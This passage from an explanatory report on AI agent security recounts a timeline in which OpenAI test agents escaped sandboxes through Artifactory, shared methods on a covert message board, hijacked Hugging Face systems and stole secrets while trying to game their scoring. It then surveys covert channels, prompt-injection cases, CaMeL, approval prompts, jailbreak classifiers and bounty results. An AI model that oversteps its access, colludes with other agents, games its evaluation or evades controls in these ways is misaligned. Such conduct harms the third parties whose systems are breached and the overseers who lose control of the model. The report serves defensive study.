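| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Others, which had limited web access, used login tokens they had found online to write to Hugging Face. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
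| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the test. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI found signs that someone had gained administrator access and took the service offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI started a rebuilt Artifactory, with the known flaw blocked and the agents' shared login removed. It then resumed its security tests. |
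| 8 July | Just after midnight, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. That afternoon they started a new message board. |
| 9 July | Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Network controls stopped the second from reaching the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. |
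| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. |
| 11 July | Agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets, first to read secrets and then to run commands on its servers. |
| 12 July | Agents gained administrator-level access to Hugging Face's systems and collected passwords for its databases and internal messaging. |
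| 13 July | Agents downloaded private source code before Hugging Face cut off their access. They also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator logins. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 19 July | At 12:03 an alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity. Over the next five hours agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster, a group of connected computers. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37. |

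OpenAI connected its own alert to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. The alert had come 68 days after the first note. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of model reasoning on these tests.

Artifactory was the agents' main way out throughout. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory needed one to download packages, and agents found ways to make it send other requests for them. OpenAI had in effect confined the agents but trusted a service they could call, which is the arrangement Lampson warned about. Fixing individual flaws didn't help for long. Agents got through Artifactory again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started running. On 20 July OpenAI cut the agents' access to Artifactory, and later removed the service from that research environment.

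The original message board didn't depend on a flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login and Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. In Lampson's terms, the board was an ordinary storage channel. Removing the shared login did not close the channel, since the agents could build the July board with only the access they needed to install packages.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but after one agent found a way out, the method spread to many others through a shared message board. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files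 on the main July board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents looked for a way to cheat instead. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

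The models' own judgement was a poor backup for the sandbox. Some agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though their reasoning showed they knew it was outside their task.

Earlier leaks may have made the later escape more likely. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In one of the training runs behind the model, it probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which taught the model to try again. A leaky sandbox can therefore do lasting harm in training even if nothing important gets out.

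The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning but not the safeguards, so the account of how the sandbox failed comes from OpenAI's investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the investigation's main findings.

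*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which Claude, too, had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests.

### OpenAI's offline environments

After the incident, OpenAI required risky code to run in virtual machines surrounded by two independent layers of network control. These changes reduced its reliance on any one barrier but didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training found a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the mistake to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after the July attack as insufficient.

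In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would train without access to the live internet. The models still need to practise searching and reading web pages, so the company copied a large number of pages into an offline collection that they can search and browse. Cutting off live access removes a capability as well as strengthening the sandbox. It also makes training less realistic, since a saved page can't respond as a live website would.

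According to 程, OpenAI considers full physical separation of the environment impractical because its training systems rely on outside services to run and monitor experiments. It kept a few controlled connections for functions such as logging and checking identities, then had its strongest models look for ways out.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this exercise as a test of the new boundaries. The company asked teams of agents to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI gave the teams source code and technical documents to help, and the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens.

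The agents achieved all three, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). They combined software flaws to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the computers underneath. They also found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that had some connection to the internet. Agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets with no network connection and no shared file that both could write to. They used small timing differences in the processor's cache, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. Other channels used shared storage and competition for processor time.

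OpenAI says most of these channels were slow and would be difficult to exploit. A slow channel is of little use for copying a large dataset, but an agent could still use it to send a password or a brief description of a new flaw, which could help other agents escape.

We can't infer from the exercise how often a model would escape during ordinary training, because OpenAI had told these agents to attack and a model in training would not normally have the source code. But the agents in July broke out even though they had started without instructions to do so. The red team reported more possible flaws as OpenAI used more tokens, so a longer search might well have found more.

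DIGIT reports that OpenAI responded with software fixes, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. OpenAI also worked with the maintainers of gVisor and two other open-source isolation systems to repair flaws in their software. These repairs should benefit other companies that use the systems.

### Which part of the sandbox failed

The failures fall into three groups, which need different remedies.

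| Kind of failure | Examples | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the isolation | An agent broke out of a container through a kernel flaw on 19 July. Red-team agents escaped from virtual machines in October. | Repair the flaw and add another independent layer. |
| Flaw in an exposed service | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory in May and July. In October, agents found weaknesses in most of the remaining connected services. | Remove the service or confine it as tightly as the agent. |
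| Misconfiguration | OpenAI gave agents a shared Artifactory login. A mistake in its DNS settings gave a model internet access in September. | Correct the setting and keep testing that it stays correct. |

Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI hasn't said which part of the sandbox failed in the NanoGPT case. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public, so poor maintenance contributed as much as the flaw itself.

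On 9 July, the agent that had taken over its virtual machine still needed Artifactory to get past the network controls outside that machine and reach the internet. A stronger virtual machine would have made that agent's work harder, but other agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory the day before.

In May 2026 Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own products, concluding that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds for itself. It described gVisor and the hypervisors it uses as dependable, and said the part that had failed was a network proxy it had written itself. OpenAI's experience only partly supports that conclusion, because Artifactory was an established commercial product. But Artifactory was made to distribute packages, and it was a poor choice as a barrier against thousands of agents trying to get out. OpenAI's agents later found flaws in gVisor,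 which suggests that even well-tested isolation software needs retesting as models improve, although the flaws don't show that an agent could have escaped from Anthropic's containers.

Misconfiguration may be the hardest group to eliminate. OpenAI notes that gaps can open when people make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a sandbox that passed its tests one month may have gaps the next. The company is developing tools that use its own models to check sandbox boundaries regularly.

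## Limiting permissions

A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, and permission scoping limits what the agent can do there. For example, the shop's database rejects delete commands from the agent's login.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Good permission scoping follows two of the eight design principles for secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges needed for the job. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

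Both principles are hard to apply to agents. Least privilege assumes that someone knows in advance what the job needs. An agent that only summarises documents never needs to move money, but people give general agents many kinds of work. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that a user may ask a coding agent to summarise a file, write code, run it and query company data, all in one session. A fixed set of permissions that covers all four tasks gives the agent more access than it needs for most of them.

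Complete mediation fails when an agent can reach an object by a route that the check doesn't cover. In Cowork, for instance, a shortcut inside a shared folder can point to a file outside that folder. Anthropic says the software must therefore work out where the shortcut leads before checking whether the agent may open the file.

### The confused deputy

A program can need every permission it has and still use one on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's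 billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to keep them apart. Letting the compiler write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing data, but a customer could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics file by naming it.

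Hardy's solution was to give the compiler an unforgeable ticket for each file, which identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. The compiler would use its own ticket to write the statistics and a ticket from the customer to write the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give the compiler.

Whenever the shop's agent reads a customer's email, it is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's authority to edit records, and the email may contain a stranger's instructions. The database checks only the agent's login, which is the same whether an edit serves the shop or the stranger. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep expects agents to multiply this problem "at superhuman rates".

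### Credentials, allowlists and argument checks

The simplest way to limit permissions is to give the agent a weaker credential. A read-only login prevents changes, and a short-lived one limits how long a thief can use it. For each session, Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with fewer rights than the user's login, and revoking the token leaves that login working. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset would not have worked if they had expired.

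O'Reilly's article proposes going further for general agents. The agent would hold no dangerous credentials and would request one for each action. If a check outside the model approved the action, the credential would exist only until the action finished. Nobody would need to predict the agent's whole job, but any code the agent ran would still need a sandbox.

An allowlist names the folders, commands or web addresses that an agent may use and blocks everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this approach to listing what is forbidden. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, so people soon notice it, while a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years.

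But allowlists can go out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma showed that hostile text in a web form could make Salesforce's Agentforce agent send customer data to an outside server. According to O'Reilly, the researchers had bought the server's domain for about five dollars after its registration expired, and the domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted domains.

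Code can also check the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the model passes to the tool. In O'Reilly's example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices only from registered suppliers and only up to $50,000, and a person must review anything above $10,000. If a hostile email causes the model to try to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the check rejects the call before any money moves, without having to detect the trick. But it would let through a false $9,000 invoice in a registered supplier's name.

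Such a check needs values in fixed fields, because ordinary code can't reliably interpret free text, and a trick that works on the first model could also work on a second. A model may extract an amount from an email, but the check should compare that amount with the company's own records. Some decisions, such as whether an email is fraudulent, can't be reduced to fields and limits. O'Reilly recommends human review and reversible actions for these decisions.

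### The Cowork leak

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so its allowlist included the API's address. The API can also store files. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's account key. The network proxy let the upload through because the API's address was on the allowlist.

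The allowlist worked as written, but it was too broad. By allowing its own API, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting every function the agent can reach through the listed domains. OpenAI had a similar problem with Artifactory, which its agents were supposed to use to install packages but could also use to pass messages.

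Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to the API only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so the proxy rejects an attacker's key. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because complete mediation requires identifying the source of each request, and Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. Developers who allow a public file-sharing or code-hosting site face the same problem, since an attacker can open an account there too.

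### Combinations of permissions

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an email assistant that receives a message telling it to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The attack requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta" two months later. If the assistant lacks any one of the three, an attacker can't use injected text to steal the data.

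Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar rule by Tim Kellogg that also covers damage. No agent should have more than two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change things or send data out. The shop's agent has all three, because it reads customers' emails, opens their records and edits them.

The shop could divide the work between two agents. One would read the emails, with no access to the records, and pass on only fixed fields such as a customer number and a type of request. The other would edit the records without seeing the emails. Red Hat says this design greatly reduces successful injections in benchmarks, but developers have to build it separately for each application. The second agent may also perform worse because the fixed fields leave out context.

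Kellogg's rule works only if someone has labelled every tool and data source correctly, and Red Hat warns that attackers can tamper with sources that were once trustworthy. The rule also does little about model misbehaviour, since an agent that reads no outside data can still delete the wrong records while removing duplicates.

### How CaMeL works

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed letting an agent use private data and untrusted content together while controlling where each piece of data can go. Their system is called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability is the computer science term for a ticket like Hardy's. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

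Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a plan as a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
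2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables without showing them to the planning model.
3. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter gives the notes to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their labels, so an address taken from untrusted notes is also untrusted.
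5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of ordinary code that examines the labels on the arguments and allows or rejects the call.

Separating the two models would not be enough without the labels. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address, and the plan would then send the document to the wrong person. With the labels, CaMeL tracks which values came from the user and which came from someone else, which Tymshare's compiler could not do. A CaMeL policy can then reject any email to an untrusted address or ask the user to approve it.

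### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls set out in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the security policies apply to every tool call. Neither part depends on a model recognising an attack, so an attacker can't add a step to the plan by repeatedly rewording the attack.

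The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it therefore offers no protection when someone tricks the user into giving the agent a hostile prompt. They also warn that secrets could leak through timing, error messages or the number of times a step repeats, which are covert channels in Lampson's sense. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the plan is good. If the planning model decides to delete one record of each duplicate pair, a policy that checks only where the values came from may allow it.

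CaMeL also depends on its interpreter being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies cases in which the interpreter failed to label a value as secret or untrusted, and a retry loop outside the interpreter that could leak a secret one bit at a time. No one has proved that CaMeL's tracking catches every flow of secret or untrusted data, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves named formal verification as an important next step.

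### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes fewer ordinary tasks than an unprotected agent, partly because the planning model must write a program for data it hasn't seen and partly because the policies block some legitimate steps. Researchers usually measure the loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks and a set of prompt-injection attacks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, while *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) covered all 97.

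| Test of CaMeL on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Figure reported by Tallam and Miller in 2025 | 67% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies off | 67–71% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks, adapted version of CaMeL | 30% |

Different models and adaptations probably explain much of the spread. Garby and colleagues isolated the effect of the policies by using the same models and tasks with the policies on and off. They used only 16 tasks, each run three times. Turning the policies on cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The measured gain in security was small. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them.

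That comparison probably understates what the policies contribute. About two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop them. An attacker who could guess the plan would focus on changing the values it uses, and only the policies guard against that.

AgentDojo also provides little evidence of how much CaMeL helps the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks designed to adapt to GPT-5.5 might still succeed. CaMeL helps such a model by blocking kinds of attack that the benchmark doesn't include.

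CaMeL lowers task completion less when the model is stronger. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL without policies to each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Strict permissions will still block some useful tasks, however good the models become. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, the payment has to depend on untrusted text, which a strict policy forbids. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this trade-off and whose designs deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

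### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Several successors try to recover the lost tasks by making the checks more precise. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes checking each argument according to its role in the tool call, so untrusted text might be allowed in a message's body but not as its recipient. On three models, this method completed 38–46% of AgentDojo tasks, 8–16 percentage points more than CaMeL, and no attack succeeded against either. The system in *SecureClaw* completed 59 of the 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same test, but 4 of 629 attacks succeeded against it and none against CaMeL.

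Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. When planning, the agent can choose in advance to trust a particular piece of outside data. The agent completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, and 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file that the attacker had changed. Removing the agent's ability to trust outside data blocked this attack, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

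CaMeL judges tool calls one at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about their order. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs. For example, it can require a security team's plan to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. In one test, the extension caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express. Checking the order of steps can also catch a bad plan that the model wrote without an attacker's influence. Checks are still needed during the run because some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, aren't known in advance.

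The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one agent can include untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treats the text as trusted. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels.

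Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model plan in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but a fake button could still lead the agent into a harmful branch of the plan. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site.

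### Approval by a person

When no rule determines whether to allow an action, the harness can prompt a person to decide. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to use judgement. Claude Code's original permission prompts worked this way.

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the company uses the term "approval fatigue" for users' declining attention to them. The approval rate doesn't show how well the prompts worked, because most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Someone who approved 93% of requests at random would let through about 93% of the harmful ones, while someone who read every request might let through almost none. Measuring the safeguard's strength would require knowing what share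 of harmful requests users approve.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic warns that these signs become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

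Approval prompts don't protect users if the action happens before they answer, as it did in the three Claude Code flaws reported by January 2026. In the most direct case, the downloaded project's settings contained a command that ran before a developer who only wanted to review the code could refuse to trust the folder. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as they would a request from the internet.

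An approval prompt resembles permission scoping because code outside the model always holds the action until someone answers, but the answer depends on that person's attention and judgement. A prompt that users routinely approve therefore belongs in the same tier as a classifier whose error rate nobody has measured. If the user switches to automatic approval and only watches the agent work, the safeguard is closer to a monitor. Anthropic now uses a classifier to handle many of Claude Code's approvals for safer actions.

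Studies that simulate human approval can make it look more dependable than it is. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a permission system on AgentDojo with simulated human approval, and the system lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points. A simulated person doesn't get tired or distracted, so the test can't measure how well the same approval prompts would protect a real user.

Asking for approval less often should help. The shop owner might well read a request to delete a customer's record if one came up each month, but probably wouldn't if there were fifty a day. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read ordinary data without asking, requesting a quick confirmation for changes in the user's own workspace when untrusted data is involved, and requiring stronger approval for payments, outgoing email and anything irreversible.

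## Classifiers that block inputs, outputs and actions

Some decisions don't fit a fixed rule, and people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. A developer can give these decisions to a classifier, and the surrounding software blocks anything the classifier scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier can recognise harm that no list of permitted values would catch, and it doesn't get tired. However, it lets some harm through and blocks some legitimate work.

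### Where a classifier acts

An input classifier reads a request before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. An action classifier reads a proposed tool call while the harness holds it. All three can block harm before it happens, whereas a monitor may raise the alarm after the action has taken effect. But the request, answer or action has to wait for a blocking classifier, so the classifier must be fast and use little compute, and it can use only what has happened so far.

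A classifier's protection also depends on the software that blocks what it flags. In an early trial at Anthropic, a fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester appear to have beaten the classifiers completely.

A system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer the requests that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged in Claude Fable 5 and later in Fable 5.1. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, although the weaker model may be easier to attack.

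### How developers train one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method that Anthropic still builds on. It has four steps:

1. The developer writes a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow school chemistry.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
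3. The developer multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. The developer adds a large stock of ordinary harmless text and fine-tunes a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

The list of allowed content keeps the classifier from blocking a whole subject. A developer who later wants to block something else can edit the constitution and generate new training data. An output classifier must classify unfinished answers, so it learns to predict at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful.

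### Setting the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on a collection of real multi-turn conversations.

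Limits that low are necessary because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 honest ones, so 98% of blocked requests would be honest.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones, and it calls these requests the "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and at launch it blocked almost every biology request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier then cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

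Retraining a classifier can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, which moving its threshold can't do. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no miss rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more permissive.

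False alarms are a particular problem for agents because they make many requests during one task. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time with Fable 5 on the FrontierBench benchmark, but only 5% with Opus 5.

### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every harmful question in a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

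Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested two versions of a model protected by classifiers. In the first, the classifiers looked for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get this version to answer ten forbidden questions, and about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it refused about 44% of ordinary requests on claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

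The second version, which was practical to use, covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with automated jailbreaks, including kinds that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human testing therefore provide little evidence about the version that people could have used.

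### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design, both caused by judging requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues still worried that attackers could find disguises that lower performance less, because these two lowered it by different amounts.

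The new system judges each answer together with the request that led to it. To save money, it first checks all traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model computes that activity anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Combining them works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

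The table compares the system with its predecessors. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
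| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier in the second row. The gain in security is less certain than the saving. Testers found only one serious flaw in the final system, but if it had been no stronger than the system in the first row, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time in a test of that size.

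Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage system in the third row found none either, but experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. Surviving a bounty programme shows that a system is hard for its participants to break, but better-equipped attackers may still succeed.

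### Jailbreaks against current models

Fable 5 went through a similar bounty programme. SC Media reports that testers made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get help with hacking and could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the models differ too. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

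For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a scale Anthropic proposed. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't rule out a jailbreak of "high" severity, one level below.

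Developers and researchers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several companies' models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Protection varied by type of request, with testers needing five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies attributes the progress to engineering investment, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Testers who adapted their attacks to the defence had by then beaten every system AISI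 had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Companies are hard to compare because they publish results for different safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers, including some that read the model's internal activity, but these figures measure the model's own refusals and don't show how much protection the classifiers add.

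### Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent can do damage without producing any forbidden text, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless actions such as reading a file run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later. The classifier judges all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before the harness runs them.

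The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

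The main target is overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

Every action that reaches the classifier gets a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data.

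| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

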